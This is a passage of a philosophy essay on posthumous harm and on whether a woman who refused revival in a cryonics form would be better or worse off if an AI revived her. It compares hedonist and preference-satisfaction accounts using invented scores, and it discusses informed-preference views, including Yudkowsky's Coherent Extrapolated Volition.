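Perhaps the harm has no date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this could work for death. If Sam dies early, his life may be worse than the longer one he would otherwise have had. If it is, that fact has no date, just as the fact that 6 is less than 7 has no date.

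The comparison works for Sam because his death deprived him of good years. The loss of the bookkeeper's brain didn't deprive her of any, so someone must first explain why it was bad for her at all. Most harms are also bad for someone at a particular time. A headache is bad for someone while it lasts, and if mocking a living man behind his back is bad for him, it is presumably bad for him when it happens. As Heathwood says, it looks rather ad hoc to claim that only posthumous harms are bad at no particular time.

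The most popular answer is that the harm occurs during the person's life. George Pitcher defended this view in 1984, Feinberg came to accept it, and Luper defends a version of it. On this view, the bookkeeper was already worse off in 2039, because she wanted her brain to be useful and it was not going to be.

### Does this require backward causation?

On Pitcher's view, the staff did not reach back two years and hurt her. He used two examples, both of which Hauskeller describes, to show why. In one, Bishop Berkeley's son William has a genetic condition that means he will die young, and Berkeley dies before him. Pitcher says that having a son who was going to die young was a misfortune for Berkeley while he was alive, although he never knew about it. The example makes Pitcher's point a little too easily, because William's condition already existed in his father's lifetime, whereas there may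 have been nothing in 2039 that would make the bank run out of freezer space.

Pitcher's other example doesn't have this weakness. If the world blew up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, that would make it true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. The explosion would make this true without causing anything to happen to Reagan during his term.

Heathwood gives a smaller example, in which Mia smokes a cigarette and announces that it is the last she will ever smoke. Five years later she smokes another. The earlier cigarette therefore wasn't her last, though the later one has no physical effect on it. Similarly, whether the bookkeeper's wish comes true depends on what happens in 2041 and afterwards, because that is what the wish is about. If it is bad for people to have wishes that won't come true, it was bad for her while she had this one, and this doesn't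 require a later event to cause an earlier one.

Hauskeller objects that if the future is open, it can't already be true in 2039 that the staff will throw the brain away, because then they could not do anything else. Many philosophers would reply that a prediction can be true without forcing anyone to act as predicted. Heathwood adds that even if claims about the future become true only when the event occurs, the wish would just become unfulfilled in 2041. That might cause other problems, but it would not be backward causation. Pitcher's view also doesn't mean that the staff were to blame before they had done anything. Belliotti points out that the blame can begin with the act even if the harm came earlier.

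Choo (2025) makes a better objection to the date in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, arguing that even preference theorists should deny that posthumous events can benefit the person who died. The argument relies on two principles. The first is that a person benefits from a fulfilled wish only while she has the wish, since otherwise the supposed benefit would mean nothing to her. The second is that she doesn't benefit until everything the benefit requires has happened. Suppose researchers had used the bookkeeper's brain after all, as she wanted. She couldn't have benefited until they used it, but by then she was dead and no longer had the wish, so there was no time at which she could have benefited.

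Pitcher's defenders could say that the benefit requires only that researchers will use the brain, which was already true in 2039. Choo offers a counterexample. In 2025 Eve wants to get pregnant in 2026, and she does. If it is enough that the pregnancy will happen, it should also be enough that Eve will want it. Both were already true in 1999, so her wish would have been satisfied then, before she had it. This is absurd, and Choo asks for a reason to treat the two conditions differently.

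A wish can't be satisfied or unsatisfied before it exists, just as a cigarette can't be anyone's last before it exists. But people can wish for things that don't exist yet, so it seems Eve's wish could be satisfied in 2025 without having been satisfied in 1999.

It is less clear whether getting what you want is like smoking your last cigarette. Choo compares it to getting tenure. An academic whose application will succeed next month does not have tenure today. This comparison seems right for benefits, since it would be strange to say that the bookkeeper got what she wanted in 2039 because researchers used her brain in 2041. But it sounds natural to say that in 2039 she was hoping for something that was never going to happen. Pitcher's view is therefore more convincing for harm than for benefit, although most philosophers expect it to be true of both or of neither.

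Objective-list theorists have more trouble saying when a posthumous harm occurs. Preference theorists can at least point to the time when the person had the wish, but things on an objective list can be bad for a person who has no wish about them. Kant seems to have held that if someone repeats a slander about him in a hundred years' time, it injures him now. Barbara Baum Levenbook argues that degradation is bad for people in itself, and gives as examples the sexual abuse of a woman in a coma and then of a corpse. But suppose a man never cared whether people mocked him, and they mock him after he dies. If this is bad for him, there is no reason to pick one day of his life over another as the time when it was bad.

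### Which wishes count?

The usual case for posthumous harm therefore relies on the idea that it is bad for people when their wishes go unfulfilled. But this can't be true of every wish. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease thought to be fatal. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger recovers. If every satisfied wish benefits the person who has it, this recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. He suggests that preference theorists should count only wishes about one's own life.

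The bookkeeper had wishes of both kinds. She may have wanted someone to find a cure for dementia, and if a laboratory finds one in 2060 without her help, that is much like the stranger's recovery. Her wish about what happens to her brain is more plausibly about her. Heathwood mentions the alternative of counting aims instead of wishes. The bookkeeper acted on her wish by signing a form, whereas Parfit did nothing to help the stranger. Either rule would allow posthumous harm.

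Mark Overvold would not count wishes about what happens after death, because he found it hard to see how anything could affect a person's interests once she no longer exists. He proposed counting only wishes for events that require the person to exist when they happen. Playing tennis next week passes this test, but a burial or a good reputation does not. Concurrentists also exclude the dead, because they think getting what you want benefits you only if you still want it at the time.

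Overvold's rule will not persuade someone who thinks that the bank's staff did harm the bookkeeper, since its purpose is to exclude such harms. Heathwood concludes from this disagreement that philosophers can't simply work out which theory of welfare is true and then apply it to the dead, because their views about the dead affect which theory they accept.

According to Kultgen, Douglas Portmore argues that any plausible preference theory needs restrictions that rule out posthumous harm. Portmore says that nobody has found a good rule that excludes wishes unconnected with a person's own life but includes a wish for fame after death. The lack of such a rule is a serious problem for fame, which depends largely on what strangers think. It seems less serious for the bookkeeper, because her wish was about part of her own body. As Choo notes, Portmore also argues that counterintuitive results follow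 if how well off someone is now can depend on future events.

### Rosa and the cult

If wishes about the time after death count, their effects could last a very long time. Hauskeller imagines writing a philosophical masterpiece that someone destroys soon after his death. His life would then turn out to have been worse than it seemed. Two hundred years later, somebody finds a secret copy and he becomes famous, so his life would turn out to have been good after all. A thousand years after that, everyone has forgotten the book. Hauskeller finds it very counterintuitive that a life could keep getting better and worse in this way.

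In Kultgen's version of the problem, a woman called Rosa achieves all her goals and dies contented at a hundred. Her only wish about what happens afterwards, and not a strong one, is that people say only good things when they speak of her. Nearly everyone forgets her, but her neighbours decide she was the Antichrist and start a cult. Its members speak ill of her every day, though nobody else listens. If each insult is slightly bad for Rosa, and the cult lasts for thousands of years, the insults will eventually outweigh everything good in her life, and her life will not have been worth living. Kultgen thinks we should reject the idea of posthumous harm rather than accept this.

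Placing the harm in Rosa's lifetime, as Pitcher would, doesn't help. Her life would then have stopped being worth living as soon as she formed the wish, which is just as hard to believe.

One might reply that Rosa's wish can fail only once, because the first insult already makes it false that people say only good things about her. Kultgen answers with Michael and Dwight, who never find out that their partners are unfaithful. Michael's partner kisses someone else once, while Dwight's has a long affair and cheats fifty times. If unfelt harm exists, Dwight surely suffers more of it than Michael. Perhaps his wish for a faithful partner fails fifty times, or fails to a greater degree, or perhaps he has many similar wishes. Kultgen argues that whichever explanation we choose will also apply to Rosa.

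A defender of posthumous harm could accept that Rosa's life was not worth living, but Kultgen thinks this has absurd consequences. Suppose someone tells Rosa about the cult on her thirtieth birthday and says that she can prevent it by killing herself. It would be unreasonable for her to give up seventy wonderful years to avoid many small insults after her death. It might be reasonable if she faced decades of torture.

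One could also hold that posthumous harms, however many, can never outweigh the good in a life. Kultgen replies that this makes them trivial. If any harm to the living is worse than any amount of posthumous harm, then a barely noticeable dip in someone's happiness is worse than an endless series of the worst things that could happen to her after death. But the argument from unfelt harm starts from the idea that betrayal is a serious misfortune even for someone who never feels it.

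Each insult could instead do less harm than the one before, or the harm could stop at some limit. Kultgen objects that two identical insults would then do different amounts of harm merely because one came later. In one example, an old acquaintance secretly slanders a travelling salesperson in every new town for thirty years, and Kultgen sees no reason why the slander should do less harm in the last town than in the first.

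But there may be a good reason, which is that wishes can fail by degrees but can't fail more than completely. If a woman wants her letters to survive her and a fire destroys them all, nothing anyone does to the ashes makes her wish fail any further. After a few centuries without a kind word about Rosa, her wish has also failed about as badly as it could, so later insults add very little harm. The total harm can't exceed how much the wish mattered to her, which was only a little. Dwight's wish can still fail more badly than Michael's. The same limit applies to the living salesperson, so the dead don't need a special rule.

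Preference theorists can also use Kultgen's birthday case against him. David Boonin, who defends posthumous harm, weighs felt and unfelt harms by how much the person would want to avoid them. Kultgen thinks this is compatible with Rosa's fate, since each insult gets a small weight and the weights add up. But if we asked Rosa about the whole series at once, she wouldn't give up seventy good years to prevent it, and she might not give up a good weekend. By her own preferences, thousands of years of insults matter little, and her life was well worth living. If harm should be measured this way, the mistake was to weigh the insults separately and add them up.

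Anyone who does add up these harms will have the same problem with the living. Suppose Rosa also wants people to speak well of her during her life, and several billion people on a distant planet insult her every day without her ever hearing of it. If each insult is slightly bad for her, together they could make her life not worth living, even without any posthumous harm. Kultgen's argument therefore seems to count against adding up unfelt harms in general, and gives us little reason to think that death makes a difference.

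If the staff harmed the bookkeeper by throwing her brain away, the harm was limited by how much she cared whether it was useful.

### What revival changes

Most of these problems arise because the dead person never exists again, which is why Heathwood sets aside the possibility of an afterlife. If people remain conscious after death, later events can be good or bad for them in the normal way, for example by causing them bliss or torment. Later events could also be good or bad for the bookkeeper after her revival, provided that the woman who wakes really is her.

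Suppose the bank keeps her brain, an AI revives her after two hundred years, and she has a headache the following week. The headache comes after her death, but she exists when it happens and feels it, so it meets both the existence requirement and the experience requirement. Even a hedonist would say it is bad for her. An afternoon she enjoys is likewise good for her.

The bookkeeper might not exist while the AI does its work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that even if a person exists again after its machine takes her apart and reassembles her, she doesn't exist while her atoms are in storage. But the AI could still harm the bookkeeper by causing things that happen to her later, just as the company could harm Jules by dumping toxic waste before Jules existed.

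We can compare two whole lives, one that ends at eighty-four and one that also includes whatever happens after her revival. This doesn't require knowing how well off she was while she was dead, which may not be a sensible question. Philosophers make the same kind of comparison when they say an early death is bad for someone.

Events during the two centuries in between are harder to assess. Suppose the staff put her brain on display in the lobby in 2100. If she finds out after her revival and is upset, the display was bad for her in an ordinary way. If she never finds out, any harm is unfelt, but once revived she can have wishes about the past. Choo thinks such wishes can affect welfare. In one of Choo's examples, a woman called Helen takes up singing again at fifty and wants to have sung well as a student. If she did sing well, that is good for her now, even if she never learns it. So if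 the revived bookkeeper hopes the staff treated her brain with respect, the fact that they did could be good for her once she is awake. On Choo's view, it could not have been good for her if she had stayed dead.

Under Overvold's rule, a wish to be revived would count towards a person's welfare, because she can't wake up unless she exists. But the bookkeeper's wish to stay dead would not count, because it doesn't require her to exist. It would be odd for a theory of welfare to count wishes for revival but not wishes against it. One solution is to count what people are averse to as well as what they want. The bookkeeper was averse to waking up, which would require her to exist, so her aversion would count.

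If the woman who wakes is only a replica, the bookkeeper still doesn't exist, and it is as hard to explain how anything could be good or bad for her as it is for any other dead person. Making a stranger from her brain could be bad for her only if other events after her death, such as the staff throwing the brain away, could be bad for her too.

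## Is someone who refused revival better or worse off for being revived?

The American philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son had decided to celebrate turning fifty by riding a roller coaster, but no longer wanted to when the day came. Brandt thought that anyone planning for the boy's lifetime welfare could ignore the childhood wish. He added, as Heathwood reports, that we pay no attention to our own past desires either.

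The bookkeeper's refusal might lapse in the same way. Suppose the AI revives her in 2240, the woman who wakes really is her, and within a month she is glad to be alive. She no longer wants what she asked for on the form. If nobody needs to give Brandt's son a roller coaster ride he no longer wants, perhaps ignoring the form did her no harm. But by this reasoning, the living could ignore almost anything the dead wanted, because the dead no longer want anything.

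### A revival in numbers

Some made-up numbers will help to compare the theories. Suppose we weight each of the bookkeeper's preferences by its strength, and her refusal has a weight of 10. Leaving the refusal aside, her revived life contains satisfied preferences with a total weight of 60 and frustrated ones with a total weight of 20. Its pleasures exceed its pains by 40. Nobody can measure welfare like this, and other numbers would give other results. According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, most or all preference theorists agree that stronger desires count for more, but they agree less on whether it also matters how long someone has had them.

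Hedonism gives +40, because it counts only pleasures and pains. Her refusal matters on this view only if remembering it upsets her, and the 40 already includes any such upset.

The simplest preference-satisfaction theory adds up her satisfied preferences and subtracts her unsatisfied ones. That gives 60 − 20 − 10, or +30, so she is better off revived, though by less than if she had never refused.

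Adding up satisfied preferences is a further assumption. Someone can think it is better to satisfy a preference than to frustrate it without thinking it is good to acquire new preferences and satisfy those. In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Hemmerich (2023) argues that preference theories need an explicit rule for combining satisfactions, and sets out four possible rules.

The +30 also depends on what we compare revival with. Leaving the bookkeeper dead would give her what she asked for, and if that is worth +10 to her, revival makes her better off by only 20. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) suggests a reason to count getting what she asked for as zero instead. Most people dislike having a headache but are neutral about not having one. A day without a headache adds nothing positive to their lives, and they couldn't improve their lives by acquiring more wishes not to have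 headaches. The bookkeeper's refusal seems similar. She was against being brought back, so leaving her dead avoids something bad without adding anything good. If she had treasured the thought of staying dead, 20 might be the right figure, but the simple sum would still favour reviving her.

### Does a lapsed refusal still count?

Concurrentism, which counts only the wishes a person still has when the time comes, gives the simplest explanation of Brandt's case. On this view, the son loses nothing by staying on the ground. If the bookkeeper comes to welcome her new life, her refusal no longer counts and she scores +40, ignoring the first few weeks. If she still refuses it, perhaps because her religious beliefs haven't changed, her refusal counts and she scores +30.

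Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, finds several attractions in concurrentism. For instance, it can explain why people sometimes get what they wanted and find it worthless. They may have stopped wanting it just before they got it. But in its simple form, concurrentism weighs a preference by how strong it is when the person gets or misses what she wants. Mariqueo-Russell points out that a driver's furious urge to shout at another motorist would then count for more than his quieter, years-long wish to finish writing a book.

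This would be a poor way to measure a refusal. The bookkeeper might have objected to revival for thirty years but feel only mildly about it on the morning she wakes. By this measure, an AI could reduce the harm of overriding her by choosing when to wake her. Mariqueo-Russell would instead use a preference's average strength over the person's life and give the preference more weight the longer the person has held it. If thirty years of refusing tripled the weight of the bookkeeper's refusal, her score on the simple sum would fall from +30 to +10. But the same rule would also give more weight to anything she went on wanting for a long time after her revival.

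It's also unclear how many times a refusal can fail. To deal with preferences that change in strength, Heathwood suggested treating each desire as lasting only an instant, so that wanting something for an hour is a long series of desires. Mariqueo-Russell replies that if each instant lasts a second, someone who plays a ninety-minute football match satisfies 5,400 desires, while someone who reaches the summit of Everest may satisfy only one. If the bookkeeper was refusing to be woken, her refusal fails once. But if she was refusing to be alive again, and never changes her mind, then on this view her refusal fails every second for the rest of her life, and a weight of 10 would be much too low.

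Someone who thinks we can harm the dead needs a different explanation of Brandt's case. The usual one is that many wishes are conditional on the person still having them when the time comes. A woman who wants to go for a walk later usually wants to go only if she still feels like it then. If she doesn't, her wish is cancelled, meaning that it is neither satisfied nor frustrated (Asker 2024, *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*). The boy's wish was presumably like this. Wishes about what happens after death are different, because nobody wants to be cremated only if they still want it on the day.

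A refusal of revival could be of either kind. The bookkeeper can't have meant that the AI should leave her dead only if she still objected in 2240, since she expected to be dead then and have no opinion. But she might have meant that nobody should revive her unless she would be glad of it afterwards. Bykvist describes a bachelor with a wish of this form, who wants to marry only if he would still want to be married once he was. Someone who refuses revival because she expects to be lonely may well have a similar condition in mind. If she makes friends and is glad to be alive, her refusal is cancelled, and she scores +40 even on the simple sum.

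A devout objector probably has no such condition in mind. Bykvist observes that personal ideals don't usually depend on our continuing to hold them. Someone who wants to be honest in old age wants this even if by then she has become dishonest and no longer cares.

Unconditional wishes probably don't always count, though. Suppose someone had asked Brandt's son, at six, whether he wanted to ride the roller coaster at fifty even if he had lost the desire by then, and he had firmly said yes. Heathwood still finds it implausible that staying on the ground would be at all bad for him. The talk *Past Desires and Well-being* argues more generally that preference theorists must deny that satisfying someone's lost desires about the present contributes to her welfare, even if those desires were unconditional. But the boy's wish may be easy to dismiss partly because a six-year-old knows very little about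 being fifty. It would be harder to dismiss the wish of a woman of eighty-four who had thought about it for years.

Perhaps it matters why the wish lapsed. Brandt's son changed his mind about riding a roller coaster on his birthday, while the dead have lost their wishes only by dying, so we could ignore his old wish and still respect theirs. Heathwood isn't satisfied with this answer, because if the son had lost his wish by hitting his head, we could apparently still ignore it on his birthday.

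Heathwood's last suggestion is that the son does suffer a harm but can ignore it because it is in the past. This relies on time bias, our tendency to care less about bad things once they are over. In one of Parfit's cases, a patient learns that he either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of equally painful surgery tomorrow. He won't remember either. It seems reasonable for him to hope that he had the ten hours yesterday, even though that would mean far more pain in his life.

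If the harm of overriding the bookkeeper's refusal belongs to her first life, as Pitcher would say, the revived woman might ignore it, as the patient ignores yesterday's operation. But if everyone may ignore past harms, no one has a reason not to harm the dead. An undertaker would be free to bury a man who had asked to be cremated, even though this would be bad for the man.

Heathwood doubts that time bias extends this far. Even if the patient should prefer the longer operation in the past, it's debatable whether other people should prefer it for him, and the AI is in their position. It is also less obvious that we should discount past harms that nobody felt. A widower may care very much whether his wife was faithful thirty years ago, but not about a toothache he had that same year.

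### Boonin's answer and Asker's reply

David Boonin accepts that some lapsed wishes count and tries to explain why this sounds wrong. Asker describes Boonin's solution using the case of Chris, who for years wants to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday. A week before the birthday, his tastes start to change, and on the day his friends play the easy listening music he now prefers. It seems absurd to say that they harmed him.

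If Chris's old wish was conditional, his friends didn't frustrate it by playing easy listening. If it was unconditional, Boonin holds that they harmed him with respect to his whole life, because they added one frustrated preference to it, even though they made the rest of his life go better. He thinks the claim that they harmed Chris sounds absurd only because we are thinking about the rest of his life, where the claim is false.

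For a bookkeeper who comes to welcome her revival, this gives +30 for her whole life and +40 for the part that begins in 2240. Both figures can be correct. An AI that considered only the revived woman would use the second figure and leave out her earlier wish not to be revived, which it had overridden.

Asker thinks Boonin has answered only some of the people who find the result absurd. Others believe that once Chris has changed his mind, his old wish shouldn't count at all, or at least not in the same way. They won't be satisfied to hear that his friends harmed his life as a whole.

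In Asker's example, Andy wants his family to recite exactly one poem at his eightieth birthday party. At first he wants Maya Angelou's *Still I Rise*, but after careful thought he wants her *On Aging* instead. Both wishes are unconditional. A few days before the party, a stroke leaves him unable to want anything as complicated as a poem, and his family recites *On Aging*.

If both wishes count equally, the satisfied one and the frustrated one cancel out, and the family's choice of poem makes no difference to Andy's welfare. But surely they had a reason to choose the later one. Boonin's distinction doesn't explain this, because after the stroke neither poem satisfies or frustrates any wish in the rest of Andy's life. Asker adds the case of Alex, who makes the same change of mind about a poem for his funeral. By the time of the funeral, Alex has no remaining life at all.

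Suppose the bookkeeper signed up for cryonics at fifty, then cancelled it at eighty and wrote her refusal. If both documents count equally, reviving her satisfies one and frustrates the other, so those two wishes give the AI no reason to favor either choice. This seems wrong, because she had replaced the first document with the second. Unlike Alex, she would have a remaining life if the AI revived her, but how she felt about that life still wouldn't explain why the later document should have counted for more than the earlier one.

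Asker compares abandoned wishes to promises. If a gallery owner promises to show an artist's work no matter what, and the artist later says not to bother, the owner no longer has to show it. One of Parfit's cases seems to go the other way. A young Russian socialist who will inherit land makes his wife promise not to let him keep it. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to let him keep the land. Many people think she should keep her promise. Asker suggests they think so because the land would go to the poor, and that they would feel much less sure if he had first wanted to keep the land and later wanted to give it away.

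Asker therefore defends a rule that Steven Luper has also supported, that an event harms someone if it frustrates a wish she won't abandon before the time the wish is about. Losing a wish through death or a stroke doesn't count as abandoning it. By this rule, ignoring Andy's second wish harms him, but the rule gives no reason to think that ignoring his first wish does. Boonin rejected a similar rule as ad hoc because he saw no reason why it should matter whether someone gave up a wish or lost it involuntarily, but Andy's case seems to provide a reason.

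If the bookkeeper's refusal was about being woken, it was about a moment in 2240, and she hadn't abandoned it by then. Waking her was therefore bad for her in that respect, even if she was glad of it a month later. The simple sum stays at +30, whereas concurrentism gives +40. She might have changed her mind if she had lived to ninety, but Asker thinks that only the changes of mind someone actually has affect her actual welfare.

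Douglas Portmore objects that this kind of rule can be arbitrary. If Alex kept switching between the two poems, only the one he happened to prefer when he died would count. The rule also ignores how strong a wish was and how long it lasted, so a sudden infatuation could override decades of work. Asker replies that the rule gives one sufficient condition for harm without ruling out others, and that we could restrict it to stable, long-standing wishes.

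This is enough for Asker's purpose of showing that posthumous harm exists. It is less helpful to an AI trying to work out whether revival would be good for the bookkeeper overall, because the AI would also need to know how much weight to give the wishes that the rule leaves out.

### Creating preferences in order to satisfy them

So far, the disagreement has mostly been about whether to subtract the 10. The 60 matters more to the result, and most of it would come from preferences the bookkeeper did not have when she died. The AI would give her a life in the twenty-third century in which she came to want new things and got many of them.

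In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) describes a case in which creating a desire and then satisfying it doesn't seem to benefit the person. Someone proposes to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and if you don't get one within an hour, you will be in great pain. But you will always have plenty of the drug. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or unpleasant, and your days will otherwise go on as before.

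Parfit finds it implausible that someone could make you better off by injecting you with an addictive drug. Yet this follows if welfare is the sum of satisfied preferences minus frustrated ones. You would probably prefer not to become an addict, and would always regret having become one, but thousands of strong desires for the drug, each satisfied immediately, would outweigh that preference and the regret.

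An AI could use the same method to outweigh a refusal. Suppose it gives the revived bookkeeper the addiction, and each injection satisfies a desire worth one hundredth of a point. Over forty years she would have about 14,600 injections, worth 146 points in all. Her score on the simple sum would rise from +30 to +176, though her life would be no more or less pleasant.

Parfit shows that we can't solve this by leaving out every desire that the person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire for it to stop, and would prefer not to have that desire because she would prefer not to be in pain. If we left out that desire, the theory would imply that great pain wasn't bad for her.

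But we can't ignore every new preference either. *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) discusses a proposal by the philosopher Dale Dorsey that comes close to ignoring them all. In Dorsey's example, Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests to become one, or take a pill that replaces this desire with an equally strong desire to be a pilot, which she already is. A simple preference theory seems to give her no reason to favour either option. Dorsey replies that Faith's reasons of self-interest come from what she wants now, not from how much satisfaction she would have if her wants changed.

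On this proposal, the bookkeeper at her death would have had no self-interested reason to accept revival for the sake of things she would only come to want later. Yu thinks this is too strict. Someone who would rather have Japanese food and has never tried Burmese food has some reason to try Burmese food if she would love it. A man who is miserable because he wants to be taller would be better off if he learned to want to be the height he is.

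Yu would instead look for desires that the original story leaves out. Faith probably wants to keep the desires that are central to who she is, and she probably doesn't want anyone to change her psychology artificially. The pill would frustrate both wishes. The bookkeeper may well have felt the same. If the AI made her glad to be alive by altering her brain, a preference theorist could count the alteration against the revival. But these desires also have limited weight, so enough new satisfactions could still outweigh a refusal.

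*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a more drastic pill, which would make a happy person give up her career and the people she loves but increase her satisfaction over her lifetime. Taking it could be worse for her if she would prefer not to. Reviving the bookkeeper might have a similar effect even if nobody altered her brain, because everyone she loved could be dead and she would have to find new people to care about.

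*A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige, 1998) defends antifrustrationism, the view that having a satisfied preference is, other things being equal, exactly as good as not having the preference. Similarly, you gain nothing by borrowing money just to pay it back, although it is good to repay a debt you already have. On this view, the addict gains nothing from the injections, and the bookkeeper gains nothing from her 60 points of satisfied preferences. Only her frustrated preferences count, so she scores −20 − 10 = −30.

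She would still score −20 without the refusal, so this result has little to do with her form, though it may appeal to people who think the AI should have respected it. Suppose another woman asked for revival, gave the request a weight of 10, and could expect the same sort of life. She scores −10 if the AI leaves her dead, because that frustrates her request, and −20 if it revives her, so she would be better off if the AI ignored her request. On this view, even a wonderful life with one small disappointment is worse than no life at all, which most people will find very hard to believe.

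All these scores assume that the woman who wakes is the bookkeeper. If she is a replica, the bookkeeper gains nothing. If her refusal also ruled out copies, the bookkeeper's score is −10 under preference theories that count the wishes of the dead. Her score under concurrentism is zero, because she no longer wants anything by 2240.

| Theory | She comes to welcome her new life | She still refuses it | The woman who wakes is a replica |
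|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | +40 | +40 | 0 |
| Simple sum | +30 | +30 | −10 |
| Concurrentism | +40 | +30 | 0 |
| Antifrustrationism | −30 | −30 | −10 |

### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit's own solution to the addiction case is for a preference theory to count only what he calls global preferences, rather than add up individual desires. Global preferences are about a whole life, or some part of it considered as a whole. You prefer a life without the addiction to a life with it. You already knew about the morning desires and their satisfaction when you formed that preference, so there is no need to count them again.

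The bookkeeper's refusal looks like a global preference. She wanted a life that ended at eighty-four, and she may have known that a longer one would include good days. If so, it was a mistake to give her refusal a weight of 10 and add it to the list, because it was a preference about the whole list. If that preference decides the matter, she is worse off revived, whatever the sum comes to. This reasoning fits the objector who thinks her life is complete.

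But the bookkeeper may form a different global preference after she wakes. Parfit says we should consider the preferences a person would have in each alternative, as well as those she actually has. In his example, he can stay at home to read *King Lear* or go to a party, and he would be glad of whichever he chose. If he would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, the evening at home is better for him. Similarly, if the bookkeeper would be mildly content with a life that ended at eighty-four, but delighted with the longer one once she had it, the longer one might be better for her. Parfit's solution favours her refusal most clearly if she would prefer the shorter life whichever life she had.

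Bykvist doubts that even this would settle the question. Suppose we score her attitudes to the two lives, with positive numbers for a life she favours and negative numbers for one she is against. If her life ends at eighty-four, she is neutral about that life (0) and slightly against the longer one (−2). If she has the longer life, she favours both, but gives the shorter one 8 and the longer one 6. She prefers the shorter life in both cases.

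This seems to show that the shorter life is better for her. But she would only be neutral about the shorter life if she had it, whereas she would be pleased with the longer one. It is hard to see how a life that leaves her neutral could be better for her than one she thinks is good. Bykvist concludes that we should give up the idea that someone's preference between two lives determines which is better for her, and look instead at how she would feel about each life while leading it.

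On this view, the AI should compare how the bookkeeper feels about the shorter life if she has it (0) with how she feels about the longer life if she has it (6). It would be wrong to use her −2, because that is how she feels about the longer life if she never has it.

However, Bykvist assumes for simplicity that the lives being compared last equally long and that a person keeps the same attitudes throughout each life. Neither assumption fits revival. If the AI revives the bookkeeper, her longer life includes both the years in which she refused revival and the years in which she is glad of it. She was already leading that longer life in 2040, although she didn't know it, and she was against it then. Bykvist's principle doesn't tell us which of her attitudes to use.

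### Could a long enough life outweigh any refusal?

Suppose that in each year of the bookkeeper's new life, her satisfied preferences exceed her frustrated ones by one point, leaving aside her refusal. On the simple sum, ten such years cancel a refusal with a weight of 10, and a thousand cancel one with a weight of 1,000. As long as each year adds the same amount, a long enough life will outweigh any refusal of finite weight. Under hedonism, even a short good life is enough, because the refusal has no weight.

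Parfit gives a reason to doubt that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years. He imagines choosing between fifty years of extremely high quality and an endless life that is always just worth living, with a few small pleasures each day and nothing bad in it. If the values simply added up, the endless life would eventually be better. Parfit doesn't believe this, and thinks he would probably prefer the fifty years whichever of the two lives he was living.

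The bookkeeper might see her choice the same way, but after two centuries of progress an AI could perhaps offer her something much better than a few small pleasures. Parfit's case shows that length alone may not make a life better, but not that another thousand excellent years would be worth less than they seem.

A preference theorist could say that each extra year adds a little less value than the one before. If the first new year is worth one point and each later year is worth 3 per cent less than the last, even an endless life would never add more than about 33 points. That could outweigh a refusal worth 10 points but not one worth 40, so no length of life could outweigh a strong enough refusal. But it's hard to say why a good year should be worth less to someone at three hundred than at ninety if she wants and enjoys it just as much.

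Giving refusals unlimited weight would protect everyone who refused, even those who hadn't cared much. A woman who ticked a box because she was in a hurry to leave the clinic would count as worse off for being revived, even if she went on to live a thousand years that she loved.

If neither limit is acceptable, the simple sum has a strange consequence for an AI that wants revival to be good for the people it revives. The more strongly someone had refused revival, the longer the AI would have to keep them alive before the benefits exceeded the harm, but the strength of their refusal would not give it a reason to leave them dead.

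The same arithmetic applies to living patients. If a surgeon gives a blood transfusion to a young Jehovah's Witness who has refused one, the patient may live another fifty good years, and on the simple sum those years could easily outweigh his refusal. A preference theorist can accept that the patient is better off and still think the surgeon had no right to give him the transfusion.

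## Should an AI follow what the dead said or what they would have wanted?

Suppose the AI finds a letter in which the bookkeeper explains why she refused. She expected to wake up aged eighty-four with the same bad heart, among strangers who would treat her as a curiosity. She was wrong on every point, because the AI can give her a healthy body and there is a neighbourhood of revived people from her own century. In the last section's sums, her refusal had a fixed weight, whatever her reasons. But if she refused only because of what she expected, it's doubtful that she wanted to stay dead in the world as it is.

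Many preference theorists would look instead at her informed preference, which is what she would have wanted if she had known the relevant facts and reasoned well. Brandt called a desire irrational if it couldn't survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly confronts the desire with relevant information. Another American philosopher, Peter Railton, held that a person's good is what a version of him who was fully and vividly informed about his situation, and made no errors of reasoning, would want him to want.

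Two ideas make these theories attractive. It seems that nothing can be good for someone who could never care about it, so her good must depend somehow on what she wants. It also seems foolish to give people things they want only because they have their facts wrong. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. Anyone who knows the diamond is in box B and hands Fred box A has done what he said without helping him.

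If the bookkeeper is mistaken in the way Fred is, leaving her dead is like handing him the empty box. But Fred can look inside the boxes and change his mind. Yudkowsky thinks that, between humans, Fred's disagreement settles the matter once he has heard the argument. The AI can't explain anything to the bookkeeper without first reviving her.

### Would the adviser speak for her?

A better-informed self might be too different from the actual person to speak for her. With enough knowledge, the bookkeeper might want to spend her evenings on a mathematics problem that she can't actually follow, but that preference has no bearing on how she should spend them. Railton's version avoids this particular difficulty because it depends on what the better-informed self would want for the actual woman.

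But the adviser may judge her life not worth living. A reader's comment on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference page, describes the philosopher David Sobel's objection that an ideal adviser might find ordinary human life so inferior to its own that it would rather die than go back to it, and so recommend death. The reader suggests limiting the adviser to knowledge and skills that the person could have acquired with enough time. The adviser would then regard her as misinformed and know how to improve her situation. Another reply is that people feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. The adviser dreads becoming ordinary because it would lose what it has, a loss the woman herself has not suffered.

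In the bookkeeper's case, an adviser used to the minds of 2240 might pity her and tell the AI to leave her dead. That advice would match her form, but the adviser's reason would not be one she had.

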